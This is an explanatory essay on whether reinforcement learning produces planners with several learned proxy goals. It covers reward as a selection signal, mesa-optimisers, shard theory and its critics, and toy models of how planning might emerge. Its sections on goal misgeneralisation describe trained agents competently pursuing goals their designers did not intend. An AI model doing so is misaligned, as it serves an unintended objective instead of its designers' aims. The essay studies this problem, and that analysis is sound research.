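# Whether reinforcement learning produces bounded optimisers with many learned proxy goals

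## What it would mean for a trained network to be a bounded optimiser

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule turns the outcome into a number, and a training procedure adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. This method has produced board-game players, robot controllers and language models that work through long problems. The designers know what the scoring rule rewards because they chose it, but it is much less clear what the trained program is doing when it scores well. It might be following a set of habits, each triggered by a familiar cue. It might be planning toward a single goal. Or it might be a "bounded optimiser with many learned proxy goals", meaning a planner of limited power with several goals that happened to go along with a high score in training. Researchers in AI alignment, the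 field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, disagree about whether reinforcement learning tends to produce such planners.

The *agent* is the program that acts, and its *environment* is whatever it acts on. The agent's *policy* is the trained function that maps its observations to probabilities over its actions. Here the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called *parameters*. *Reward* is the number that the scoring rule assigns. The *training distribution* is the range of situations that come up during training and how often each occurs. If a robot practises only in mazes with red doors, a maze with a blue door is outside its training distribution.

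*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long overview of the field, states the agent's goal as choosing the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. Textbooks often put it this way, but this wording assumes an answer to the question by treating the quantity that engineers are trying to raise as the agent's own aim. The training procedure does not require the agent to have that aim, as a single step of it shows.

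### How reward changes a policy

Policy gradient methods make rewarded actions more likely by adjusting the policy's parameters directly. The simplest of them is REINFORCE, which course notes from the University of Queensland set out as a loop: let the current policy act through a whole episode, add up the reward that followed each action, adjust the parameters, repeat. For one action that earns one reward, the adjustment is

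change in parameters = learning rate × reward × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken

The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters most increases the probability of the action just taken. The learning rate is a constant that sets the size of the step. The reward scales the step, and a negative reward reverses its direction.

Suppose a policy has two actions, A and B, with one adjustable score for each. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Both scores start at 0, so each action is 50% likely. The policy happens to take A, the reward is 1 and the learning rate is 0.5. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Li, 2025) gives the gradient for this set-up, which is 1 minus the action's probability for the action taken and minus the action's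 probability for any other. Multiplying the gradient by the learning rate and the reward gives a change of 0.5 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.25 in A's score and 0.5 × 1 × (−0.5) = −0.25 in B's. The new scores make A about 62% likely and B about 38%. If the reward had been 0, the policy would not have changed.

A second rewarded choice of A would raise its probability to about 71%, a smaller gain than before, because the factor (1 − probability) shrinks as A becomes more probable. The exact figures depend on how the policy is built. A policy with one adjustable number instead of two would move from 50% to only 56% in the first step. Working systems also tend to replace the raw reward with the *advantage*, which is how much better the action did than the policy's average in that situation. A reward of 0 can then lower an action's probability if the alternatives usually earn more.

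None of these refinements changes the main point, that reward scales the update and need not be represented in the policy. Reward is not an input to the policy, and after the step the policy consists of two numbers, 0.25 and −0.25, which don't record the reward. A reward of 2 with a learning rate of 0.25 would have produced the same two numbers.

The essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* compares reward to selective breeding, rather than to the biscuit a dog gets for sitting, which is how people tend to think of it. In its example, someone asks a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from those that do and kills the rest. Over time this produces a dog that sits on command, even though no dog was ever given a biscuit. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) proposes replacing the suggestive word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because reward strengthens whatever computations led up to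 it.

This holds most cleanly for policy gradients, and Turner later added a note restricting the essay to them. Readers of *Models Don't "Get Reward"* raised harder cases. Many systems also train a value function to predict future reward, and engineers often let it share parameters with the policy, so information about reward can reach the policy. Other systems plan with an explicit model of their surroundings and evaluate imagined futures by predicted value, and it is more natural to say that these systems pursue something like reward. Saying that a network need not represent reward also leaves open that it could come to do so because this helps it score. Whether language models do this is currently disputed.

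### Why many goals fit the same reward

If reward does not give the policy a goal, any goal it has must come from something that went along with reward in training, and usually many things did. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze, where every door in training happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn identical reward in every training maze. Policies that act alike throughout training earn the same reward, so reward does not favour one over another. The difference appears only when the doors are blue and the maze also contains red boxes. The agent may then go to the blue door, go just as skilfully to a red box, or fail to pursue either competently. Researchers call the second outcome *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning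 the competent pursuit, in new situations, of a goal other than the one the designers meant to train.

A *proxy goal* is something an agent pursues because it went with reward, though it is not the reward itself. Turner argues that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for everything that is necessary and sufficient for reward in training. For example, if the agent gets reward only at the goal square, and that square is the only red thing in sight, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching the square and for reaching red.

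When policies earn equal reward, something else must determine which one training finds. Networks tend to learn simple functions, which favours some proxies over others. Training also changes the network in small steps, so it can produce a policy only if partly formed versions of that policy already do fairly well. One reader of *Models Don't "Get Reward"* infers that, of two policies with equal reward, training is less likely to find the one whose slightly clumsier version fails badly.

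The fact that many goals are consistent with training does not show that a network learns many goals. It could settle on one of them, on a blend, or on a separate cue-driven rule for each sort of maze, which would hardly count as a goal. For the same reasons, selecting a network for reward does not show that it pursues reward. Evolution selected organisms for the spread of their genes, but humans, who can plan, mostly do not plan for that. Turner relies on this comparison, as do Hubinger and colleagues, though the latter do not expect it to hold up under close scrutiny.

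### Three things that training could leave behind

Take a robot that has become good at finding doors in mazes. Three quite different things could be going on inside it.

- A bundle of heuristics. The network contains learned rules such as "red patch on the left, turn left" and "dead end, turn round". Each prompts an action in certain situations, and no part of the network compares outcomes. The robot does well because the rules are many and fit the mazes it practised in.
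- A bounded optimiser with many proxy goals. The network forms a handful of possible routes, predicts where each one leads, and evaluates the results by several standards at once: red things, door-shaped things, short walks, open space. It takes the best of the handful, which may be far from the best route there is.
- An optimiser with a single goal. The network plans here too, but one objective scores every route, and everything else matters only as a means to it.

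This list combines two separate questions, whether a network plans and how many goals it has. The answer to one need not determine the answer to the other. There could also be intermediate cases, such as a network that plans at junctions and reacts in corridors.

### Two ways to say what an optimiser is

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't show whether a system is an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching. The training procedure is an optimiser, since it searches through possible parameters for those that earn reward. If it finds a network that runs a search of its own, there are two optimisers, and Hubinger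 and colleagues call the inner one a *mesa-optimiser*, from a Greek word for "below". The term refers to the whole trained network when it runs this kind of algorithm, not to a smaller agent inside it.

The rival approach is based only on behaviour. A system counts as an optimiser if ascribing goals to it predicts what it will do better than a plain physical description does. Without that comparison, anything would count as an optimiser, even a bottle cap, because its behaviour perfectly fits the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. This approach is close to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which Hubinger mentioned as an existing alternative on the podcast AXRP (2021).

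A thermostat can be predicted as if it were an optimiser, though by mechanism it is not one. It closes a switch when the room falls below 20 degrees and opens it when the room is warm, without any search. Somebody who knows nothing of its wiring can still predict it quite well by supposing that it "wants" 20 degrees. For example, they would expect the heating to come on when a window is opened in January. But if the switch is rewired to run a cooler, the thermostat will chill the room indefinitely, which a system that compared the outcomes of its actions would not do.

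A conventional chess program meets the mechanistic definition of an optimiser because it searches through sequences of moves and scores the resulting positions. It also meets the behavioural definition, because assuming that it is trying to win lets us predict that it will punish a blunder, even when we can't predict the move. In an endgame with few pieces, a stored table listing the best move for every position could replace the program and play identically without searching. The table would still meet the behavioural definition, but under the mechanistic definition it would be a very large set of rules, not an optimiser.

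Which definition matters depends on the purpose. A system does good or harm through its behaviour, but its mechanism matters for predicting behaviour in situations nobody has tested. The search, for example, still works in positions the table doesn't cover. Hubinger and colleagues, who use the mechanistic definition, assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but they concede that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for one. A planner with many proxy goals is one of the unclear cases, because it searches but may lack a coherent objective. The wider field doesn't settle the question either, since it has a standard mathematical model of an environment but no standard model of an agent, as *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out.

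The 2019 paper does contain an argument about when training would favour search over ready-made rules. Suppose an environment has N kinds of situation, each of which calls for its own way of acting. Training supplies P bits of optimisation, where one bit is enough to halve the space of candidate policies. Of these, f(x) go into building a network that can do x bits of search for itself, and the rest spread over the N situations as stored rules. Each situation then benefits from

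(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in all. It follows that one more bit of search pays for itself whenever it costs fewer than N bits of training. With ten kinds of situation that is a stiff condition, and with a million it is a mild one, so varied environments should pull toward search. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a toy model with questionable assumptions, and it is. Real situations overlap, so that one rule serves in thousands of them. A half-built search may earn nothing, which leaves training no path of small improvements to follow. And where computing time at the moment of action is scarce, stored rules win.

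### What "bounded" adds

The word "bounded" comes from "bounded rationality", a term the economist Herbert Simon introduced in 1957. Simon was criticising the economic man of textbook theory, who knows all his options, foresees the consequences of each, and can solve the resulting optimisation problem however hard it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts that he wanted to replace this ideal with rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms really have. An example from the statistician Leonard Savage shows the problem with the ideal. Under the strict theory, someone offered a bet on a remote digit of π must compute the digit before answering, even if the computing costs more than the prize.

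A neural network is bounded in all of Simon's respects. It does a limited amount of computation before each action, makes some wrong predictions, and considers few of the available options. Its failure to find the best outcome is therefore poor evidence that it is not optimising. Every optimiser anyone has built is bounded, including the chess program, and a network with a single goal would be too. The term "bounded" distinguishes an optimiser from the ideal maximiser of theory, however many goals it has.

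Paul Samuelson and others had shifted economics from studying how people reason to studying what they choose. Simon objected because he thought the procedures people use to reach decisions were what mattered most, so his view is closer to the definition by mechanism.

### Four tests

Since neither definition settles every case, it helps to have several kinds of evidence, each of which can fail separately.

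One test is whether the agent still reaches its supposed goal outside its training distribution, where its old habits no longer lead there. A robot that finds its way through an unfamiliar maze to a red box passes, even if its designers never meant it to seek red boxes. Search should do well on this test because it works out an action for the case at hand, whereas a stored rule must already cover that case. But sufficiently general rules also work in new situations, and the test measures only behaviour.

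In a *retargeting* test, an experimenter changes what a trained agent pursues by editing the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, without retraining it. If one small edit sends the robot skilfully to a new place, then the network holds its target separately from its means of reaching it. If the network were a bundle of heuristics, one would expect the edit to disturb some rules and leave others directing the robot to the old place. Passing this test does not establish that the network searches, however, because a thermostat, which does no searching, can also be retargeted by turning its dial.

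*An internal plan that causes action* is the most direct evidence for the mechanistic definition. To demonstrate one, an experimenter must be able to read the agent's future moves from the network's activations, and changing the plan encoded there must change the moves to match. The second test is needed because a network can carry information it never uses. A chess program passes both tests easily, while a thermostat fails because it has no plan to read. Passing both tests does not show whether the network compared several plans or produced only one.

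*Stable trade-offs between goals.* An agent with several goals will sometimes have to choose between them, for example between a distant red box and a nearby plain door. We can test how much farther it will walk to reach something red, and whether that distance stays the same across mazes. Formal measures of such trade-offs exist, mostly for language models. If the agent is a bundle of heuristics, its trade-offs should vary with whichever cue is strongest. If its trade-offs are perfectly stable, its goals behave like a single goal, a sum with terms for redness, doors and short walks. The difference between a planner with many goals and a planner with one complicated goal is then largely a matter of description. Not every set of goals can be combined this way. Abel and colleagues note that treating a goal as reward maximisation requires, among other things, a definite ranking of every pair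 of outcomes, and they doubt that all goals supply one. An agent whose trade-offs change with its surroundings may plan well toward each goal and still have no overall ranking.

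## A baby that learns to want juice: shard theory's account of how goals form

Shard theory is a proposal about how reinforcement learning could produce an agent that pursues several goals without a fixed ranking over all of them. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, and Alex Turner set it out in an essay in September 2022. The essay was mainly about people, but Pope and Turner also treated the brain as evidence about artificial networks, because humans are the only known general intelligences that learned their goals partly from reward. Their running example is a baby who comes to want juice.

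### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner assume that the cortex, the outer part of the brain that handles much of perception and reasoning, starts out largely random. Genes determine which regions connect to each other, but the detailed wiring has to come from experience.

They also assume that the brain does self-supervised learning, meaning it keeps predicting its own sensations and corrects itself when a prediction fails. David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022), an overview of the theory, gives the example of guessing what is at the edge of your vision before you look at it. This learning gradually builds a *world model*, the part of an agent that predicts how its surroundings change, including in response to its actions.

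The third assumption is that the brain does reinforcement learning. Inborn reward circuits below the cortex respond to simple signals, such as sugar on the tongue, and strengthen the computations that led up to the signal.

These crude inborn circuits can register sugar but not juice, because the concept of juice forms inside the learned cortex, and Pope and Turner argue that genes can't specify in advance where it will be. The circuits also can't tell which of the baby's thoughts and movements brought the sugar. Deciding which computations to strengthen is the problem of *credit assignment*. Udell suggests that the brain might strengthen whatever ran during the last thirty seconds and was not running just before that. This very rough rule would also strengthen many irrelevant computations.

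### From a reflex to the beginnings of a plan

At first the baby moves almost at random, apart from a few inborn reflexes. Eventually some juice reaches her tongue and the sugar circuit fires, which strengthens the computations that were active. This forms a heuristic that amounts to "if there is a juice pouch in front of me, grab it and drink".

Meanwhile her world model becomes good enough to keep track of things she can't see. Suppose it represents a pouch as lying behind her, and she happens to turn round. The pouch comes into view, the old rule makes her grab it, and she tastes sugar. Reward strengthens the turn as well as the grab, because both came shortly before it. After many such episodes she turns round whenever her world model places juice behind her.

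A belief about the world triggers this second rule, whereas something she could see triggered the grab. The second rule also works by creating the situation in which the grab is rewarded. Udell describes the same kind of chaining with a lollipop. If crying at random brings a lollipop close enough to eat, reward strengthens both the crying and the eating.

Because the new rule depends on the baby's concept of juice, it steers her toward juice rather than toward reward itself. This illustrates Turner's earlier argument about reward. He and Pope expect most learned goals to attach to concepts in the world model, although some could attach to bare sensations.

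Planning begins with a small extension of this process. Predictive learning has already taught the baby what her own movements usually do, so reward can strengthen a rule such as "if I expect this movement to bring juice into view, make it". This rule relies on a prediction one step ahead, but it isn't full planning because it involves only one movement, with no comparison of alternatives. Pope and Turner suppose that such rules develop into a crude general planner, since a planner helps to obtain every kind of reward. They say little about how this happens, and critics have questioned them about it.

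While sugar rewards are forming the baby's juice rules, rewards from being near friendly adults or playing with toys are forming other rules. Udell argues that even a single kind of reward produces many goals. A baby who gets hold of a lollipop has done many things in the previous half-minute, and crude credit assignment strengthens all of them. Chance twitches won't keep leading to reward, so at most they survive as tics. But anything the baby can represent that makes reward a little more likely will gain some lasting influence on its behaviour.

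If Udell is right, reinforcement learning tends to produce many proxy goals, whereas the red doors example showed only that many goals fit the same reward. But his argument relies on credit assignment being crude, and he offers no experiment to support it. Policy gradient methods are crude in a similar way, because each update can change every parameter that affected the rewarded action. That doesn't mean every computation the update strengthens becomes a goal.

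Pope offered some evidence from language models on AXRP in 2023. A model trained on large amounts of text can represent whether one sentence logically implies another. When researchers train it further to classify pairs of sentences by that relation, it sometimes relies on whether the sentences share many words, even though it still represents implication. Pope concluded that networks tend to hold several correlates of the same quantity at once. But the classifier in his example based its decisions on word overlap, so the example does not show several proxies influencing behaviour at the same time. It also involves training on labelled examples, not reinforcement learning.

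### Shards and their bids

Pope and Turner define a *shard* as a set of learned computations that are active in certain contexts, influence decisions there, and arose from similar reinforcement in the past. On AXRP, Pope called shards "contextually-activated decision influences". The baby's juice shard consists of all the computations that rewards from juice have built into her decision-making. A *subshard* is a component of a shard that has its own trigger, such as the baby's rule for grabbing a pouch when one is in front of her.

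*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher, gives an example from adult life. Seeing a friend smile is rewarding, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet up or tell a joke. This creates a "friendship-shard", which makes the person more likely to spend time with the friend again when the friend is nearby.

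Pope and Turner estimate that most shards are optimisers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is, and they reject the idea that a shard is like a small person with its own plans. On their account, shards share a planner, and each active shard influences which plans the planner produces. Udell thinks that small shards are just triggered routines, but that large ones can become intelligent enough to negotiate with each other.

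Pope and Turner describe a shard's influence on the planner as *bidding*. When the juice shard is active, it affects the planner in ways that led to juice in the past, for instance by bringing up a memory of juice. It does this because rewards followed such recall and strengthened the habit, not because the shard works out that recalling juice will help.

The essay does not specify how strong a bid is or how bids combine. A small model can show what the idea implies, though it is only an illustration and not Pope and Turner's own formalism. Give each shard a strength, which past reinforcement has built up, and an activation between 0 and 1, which measures how far the present situation triggers it. A shard's bid is its strength multiplied by its activation. With one shard for juice and another for seeking out adults, the softmax function turns the bids into probabilities:

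probability of going for juice = e^(juice bid) / (e^(juice bid) + e^(adult bid))

If the juice shard has strength 2.0 and the adult-seeking shard has strength 1.5, their bids when both are fully active are 2.0 and 1.5, and the baby goes for the juice about 62% of the time. If the juice is then moved out of sight and the juice shard's activation drops to 0.3, its bid falls to 0.6 and the probability of going for juice falls to about 29%. The baby's preference has reversed although neither strength has changed. The two options are equally likely when the juice shard's activation is 0.75, so small changes in the scene around that point would make her preference switch back and forth.

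The model also shows why the effects of reward depend on context. Suppose further rewards raise the juice shard's strength to 2.5.

| Strength of juice shard | Goes for juice when it is in view | Goes for juice when it is out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 62% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 73% | 32% |

The extra reward adds about 11 percentage points when the juice is in view but only about 3 when it isn't. Someone who tested the baby only with the juice out of sight could easily miss most of what she had learned.

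A baby with one fixed set of preferences might also go for juice less often when it is out of sight, because she has forgotten about it or would have to crawl further. To tell the two accounts apart, an experimenter would have to change the cue while keeping the baby's knowledge and the effort of reaching the juice the same.

Udell connects this picture to bounded agents. A *utility function* ranks every possible outcome by assigning it a number. A brain can't store a ranking that large, so he suggests that it holds a rough version, split into a few shards that each contribute one term. If the shards negotiated perfectly, the agent would behave approximately like a maximiser of one blended utility function. In the small model, fixing every activation at 1 has a similar effect, because the baby then makes the same trade-off everywhere. On Udell's view, an agent with many goals and an agent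 with one complicated goal differ in how well they have reconciled their shards.

### How it differs from other models of the mind

The *rational-agent model* describes an agent as having one utility function and a good method of searching for actions that score high on it. On AXRP, Pope argued against applying this model to people, using the example of someone who hides the Oreos. A person with one fixed utility for eating Oreos and another for being fit would strike the same balance between the two wherever the Oreos were, so hiding them would only remove information. Shard theory explains the behaviour more easily. Thinking about health in the abstract activates different shards from those activated by seeing an Oreo, and while the health-related shards are active, the person can hide the Oreos to avoid activating the others.

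Udell also points out that most people avoid heroin, even though they know it would strongly activate their reward circuits, because they can foresee that it would change what they want. This is hard to explain if people want reward itself.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked whether enough simple shards could combine into something that maximises a single utility function. Pope said he used to think shards would make every mutually beneficial trade, but had come to think this would take too much computation. To give each shard the right weight, the agent would have to predict the contexts it will meet, and the number of possible contexts is enormous.

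Pope also doubted that finding a utility function would tell us much. Researchers can rewrite a neural network as a system that produces exactly the same outputs by minimising a mathematical quantity called an energy function. That function is no easier to interpret than the network's parameters and, as with the bottle cap, it doesn't reveal any preferences about the world. Filan's question is harder to dismiss for a goal that someone could state in advance, such as making money. Pope answered that the goals people endorse on reflection are much too complicated to reduce to one like that.

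*Subagent models* also explain why someone would hide the Oreos. They treat a mind as a group of smaller agents, each with its own goal. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher who condensed shard theory into nine theses in December 2022, thought shards and subagents differed in how rational they are. A subagent typically plans how to reach its goal, whereas a juice shard might do nothing until the baby sees a particular type of bottle. A proponent of subagent models replied that his subagents could also be dormant most of the time, that some just carried out habits, and that they too competed through bids. Chan agreed that the two accounts had a lot in common. Another critic complained that most of shard theory's true claims had already appeared elsewhere under different names.

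There is some evidence that brains select actions by something like bidding. In the lamprey, a primitive fish, brain regions specialise in particular behaviours, such as fleeing or tracking prey. According to the neuroscientist Stephan Guyenet, each region sends a signal to a structure called the striatum, which lets the region with the strongest signal control the muscles. The signal for fleeing strengthens when a predator is near. This supports the idea that influences on behaviour compete and that their strength depends on context, but it isn't evidence that reward created those influences or that they act through a shared planner.

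Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for lessons about AI, has an even closer model. He divides the brain into a large *learning subsystem*, which starts from scratch, and a small *steering subsystem*, which is mostly inborn and supplies rewards and basic drives. Chan suggested that Byrnes's model builds in complex drives such as disgust, while shard theory builds in only rewards, learning algorithms and a few reactions to stimuli. Byrnes replied that he more or less accepts the shorter list. He thinks the physical reaction of disgust is inborn, but people learn the concept of disgust and many of the situations that provoke the reaction. Turner said he knew of no neuroscience on which he and Byrnes disagreed. Turner and Pope mainly add an account of how learned goals interact, and the claim that it applies to AI systems as well.

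Shard theory's most distinctive predictions are about how an agent's history shapes its goals. The rational-agent model takes preferences as given, and subagent models allow some desires to be inborn. According to shard theory, a learned goal should influence behaviour most in situations like those in which reward built it up. A baby who has only ever had juice from pouches might therefore show little interest in a glass of it. More generally, someone who knew an agent's full history of rewards should be able to predict what it will pursue and where. Udell presents this as an aim the research programme has not yet achieved, and he thinks the attempt will probably fail.

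### The objection from genetics

Geoffrey Miller's *The heritability of human values* (2022) challenges the assumption that the cortex starts out largely random. Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, draws on studies of *heritability*, the share of a trait's variation within a population that is associated with genetic differences. He puts the heritability of political values at about 40%, a figure that describes variation within the populations studied, not how much of any one person's politics is determined by genes. He also cites a 2015 analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 traits, which found that average heritability was 49% and that the homes people grew up in typically made little difference.

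Miller thinks that if experience gradually builds our values, the influence of genes should fade as we grow up. For many traits it grows instead. The heritability of intelligence, for instance, rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. He also rejects the argument that genes cannot specify a fear of death because they cannot locate the concept of death in a learned brain. He says they don't need to, because evolution only has to favour patterns of development that reliably produce the fear.

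Defenders of shard theory mostly accept Miller's figures but deny that they conflict with the theory. Genes can affect people's values by changing what they find rewarding. One defender pointed out that breeders could hardly have domesticated foxes unless foxes differed genetically in this way. Turner compared values to mathematical ability, which is heritable even though he doubts that evolution built any mathematics into the brain. Genes might instead affect how well the relevant brain regions learn. A reply beneath *The heritability of human values* adds that a network can have a definite structure and still learn from scratch, and that inborn rewards can change with age, as when sex drive rises at puberty.

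These replies weaken Miller's objection, because we can't infer from a heritability figure how genes have their effect. But they also complicate the theory. If rewards vary between people and change over a lifetime, then to predict someone's values we would need to know what they found rewarding at each stage, as well as what happened to them.

The dispute matters less for artificial networks, because they have no genes and engineers choose their rewards. As Chan notes, shard theory could be right about AI systems even if it is a poor account of people. But it would then lose much of its support, since Pope and Turner rely heavily on the human case.

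### The objection from neuroscience

*Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* (2024) compares the theory with findings about learning from psychology and neuroscience. It finds the best match in *conditioning*, in which an animal learns to associate a cue or an action with a reward. In one experiment it describes, people searched for coloured circles and earned money for finding certain colours. Those colours later caught their attention more quickly, and the effect was stronger in people who released more dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's response to reward. Past reward shaped how people responded to a cue, as shard theory predicts.

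The review's main objection to shard theory is that it leaves out *top-down influences*, the effects of conscious goals and plans on attention and behaviour. Someone on a diet may start to reach for juice, remember the diet and choose water. Besides conditioning, people also learn a great deal by imitating others and from what others tell them, so many of their long-term goals may not come from their own rewards. The review adds that conditioning can work without any concept of the rewarded object, which casts doubt on the claim that most shards attach to concepts in a world model.

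On AXRP, Pope had already answered the point about top-down influences. The context that activates a shard can be a state of mind, and the shard can influence the next thought. For example, when someone notices that they are thinking rudely, a shard might activate and push their thoughts toward kinder ones. The brain could reinforce such a shard by rewarding thoughts directly, even if the person takes no visible action.

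Pope had said that quick choices about food rarely involve philosophical reflection. Filan replied that he is a vegan and turns down meat on a menu for moral reasons. Pope called this unusual, and suggested that people learn a preference for consistency, which can extend a moral principle from humans to animals.

This answer lets shard theory cover conscious reasoning, but if any thought can activate a shard and any change of mind can be a shard's effect, it becomes hard to say what observation would count against the theory. When asked whether the same shard can both suggest plans and choose between them, Pope declined to say, because he had no evidence for preferring one answer.

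A commenter on *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* suggests that shards can't hide complex computations, such as predictions of what will happen, from each other because all such computations go through consciousness. The commenter adds that people choose their explicit goals by a separate process. If so, human planning depends on more than shards' bids.

Udell also admits that shard theory has no good explanation for why people get better with age at recognising which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes long after the event and without any new punishment. The inborn circuits that do the reinforcing have no access to this improved understanding. He suggests that shards might influence what the brain goes on learning from, for instance by keeping certain thoughts out of mind.

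### The missing definition, and an attempt to supply numbers

Chan's main objection is that shard theory has no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding the shards in an agent. He wasn't sure how he would identify them in a neural network, or even in himself. Without such a procedure, we could explain any behaviour by inventing a shard for it. If the baby crawled toward a lamp, we could say she has a lamp shard, and if she then turned away, we could say another shard outweighed it.

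*A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* tries to make the idea more exact by assigning numbers to shards. Its example is an agent with one shard for eating doughnuts and another for staying thin, and it lists how much bidding power each would have in different contexts.

| Context | Doughnut shard | Thinness shard |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut in the room | 10 | 1 |
| Doughnut in the next room | 5 | 1 |
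| Mirror in the room | 1 | 10 |
| Nothing remarkable | 1 | 1 |

The proposal leaves open how to combine contexts. If there is a doughnut in this room and another in the next, adding the numbers for the two contexts gives the doughnut shard 15 bids, while multiplying them gives 50. The proposal also leaves open whether two doughnuts in one room should count twice. It suggests settling such questions with a simple simulated agent that moves around a grid of rooms. Eating a doughnut would give the agent a reward of 1 immediately and a penalty of 10 several steps later.

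A comment beneath the proposal explains how such a model could fail. Researchers would first have to say which shards they think an agent has and which contexts activate them. The model would be wrong if no consistent rule linking contexts to bids predicted what the agent does, or if the only rule that worked was as long as a list of the agent's move in every situation. This partly answers Chan, because it rules out inventing a new shard after every surprise. The comment doesn't show how to find a shard inside a network, which the proposal leaves for later work.

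Another reader asked what stops someone from attributing any behaviour to a shard's bid, and whether the constraint is that shards are supposed to be reasonably far-sighted maximisers of expected utility. The answer was "Basically, yes." That constraint would make the theory easier to test, but it conflicts with Pope and Turner's estimate that most shards are no more optimisers than a thermostat is.

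## A policy that mixes reflexes with planning: whether agency can arrive gradually

One reader complained to Turner that shard theory doesn't explain how the rules it starts with, such as "if a diamond is nearby, go to it", turn into shards that have beliefs and desires and negotiate with each other. The reader added that if shards end up as rational agents, the theory has only moved the problem of explaining agency into the head.

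Turner replied that the gap was somewhat smaller than this but still substantial. He pointed to the baby's one-step predictions about juice as part of the missing middle, and said he was trying to write pseudocode for how shards might plan. He didn't think mature shards were quite rational agents, but said he was confused about how they were agentic. He later said he got stuck on the introductory material and turned to experiments instead.

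The gap between reflexes and planning matters because training changes a network in small steps, and it isn't obvious that a network halfway between the two would do well enough for reward to reinforce it.

### When small steps can lead to planning

A toy example shows what the answer depends on. A policy contains a set of reflexes and a crude planner. Each time the policy acts, a gate picks one of the two at random, with a probability that training can adjust. The reflexes cover 90% of training situations but not the new situations that make up the other 10%.

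| What acts | Familiar situations (90%) | New situations (10%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexes always | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.92 |
| Planner always | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.78 |
| Reflexes in familiar situations, planner in new ones | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.96 |

A fixed gate uses the planner with the same probability p in every situation, which gives an average score of 0.92 − 0.14p. Any increase in p lowers this score, so training reduces p until the planner hardly ever acts, even though the planner is three times as good as the reflexes in new situations.

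Now let the gate depend on context, with one probability for familiar situations and another for new ones. The average score becomes

0.92 − 0.18 × p(familiar) + 0.04 × p(new)

Training can now make planning more likely where the reflexes fail and less likely everywhere else. Every small step in that direction increases the score until it reaches 0.96, and the policy ends up planning only where its reflexes fail.

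A fixed gate can also favour planning if the environment is varied enough. When new situations make up a share q of training, the reflexes average 1 − 0.8q and the planner averages 0.8 − 0.2q. The planner does better when q is above one third, even if it has to act in every situation. This fits Hubinger and colleagues' argument that varied environments favour search.

The example's biggest assumption is that a crude planner already exists. If a half-built planner scored 0.1 in new situations, the reflexes' 0.2 would beat it and training would close the gate there too. A planner behind a nearly closed gate would also get little training, because reward can only strengthen computations that ran. With a 1% chance of acting in new situations and none in familiar ones, it would act in about one in a thousand situations.

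The gate also has to detect which situations are new, which is hard when the reflexes respond to a familiar cue in an unfamiliar place. The example has no penalty for the time planning takes. It also separates the reflexes from the planner, but in a real network they would probably share parameters, so improving one could damage the other.

Pope and Turner suggest that predictive learning supplies most of the planner's machinery. This is plausible for a brain, or for a network that has learned to predict its surroundings, but it explains less about a network that learns from reward alone.

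### Ruthenis's account of how a planner gets its goals

Thane Ruthenis, another writer on alignment, tried to describe the stages between reflexes and planning with a story about an agent that plays platform games. In *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, the agent begins with reflexes, such as jumping when a projectile approaches. When the height of its jump starts to vary from level to level, it learns to test its jump at the start of each level and adjust its other rules by a known formula.

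Later levels combine their rules in ways the agent can't memorise. For example, the jump button might also fire a projectile in a level with fragile vases and a spiked ceiling. The agent has to work out for itself how to adjust, which requires some standard for doing well. At first it experiments by acting, but experiments can be fatal, so it learns to try them first in a simple world model. Once that model represents the level the agent is actually in, and not just levels in general, the agent can search for a sequence of actions that reaches its goal.

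At this stage the reflexes still outweigh the planner. Ruthenis expects the planner to gain influence from one batch of training to the next, because it will lead the agent into unfamiliar places, where the reflexes fail and planning is more useful. In the toy example, planning raises the share of new situations, and once that share passes one third, even a fixed gate favours planning. He says the details of this story are almost certainly wrong and offers it as an aid to intuition.

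Ruthenis's later essay, *Value Formation*, is about what such a planner would pursue. He assumes an agent whose heuristics already get perhaps half the available reward, in an environment too complex for fixed rules. Training has just produced a general planner, which takes a world model and a target and returns actions that bring the world closer to the target. Ruthenis argues that greedy training, which only makes changes that help immediately, won't give the planner reward as its target, even though that would be the obvious choice.

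One reason is that the world model may not represent whatever determines reward, just as people in the Stone Age had no concept of genes. Even if it does, the heuristics contain knowledge that the world model lacks. Ruthenis gives the example of someone resting in a forest at night who hears crunching noises and becomes alert without knowing why. A planner that bypassed this reflex would lose the information about predators encoded in it, and the agent would do worse. Building a goal out of the concept of reward would also take many updates, and the planner would contribute nothing until they were finished.

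So training keeps the heuristics that work and fits the planner around them. According to Ruthenis, heuristics can influence a planner in three ways. They can set the problem it works on, as when pain makes someone think only about how to stop it. They can bias its search for plans, as when fear keeps some options from coming to mind. They can also override the result, as when someone steps back from a danger without deciding to.

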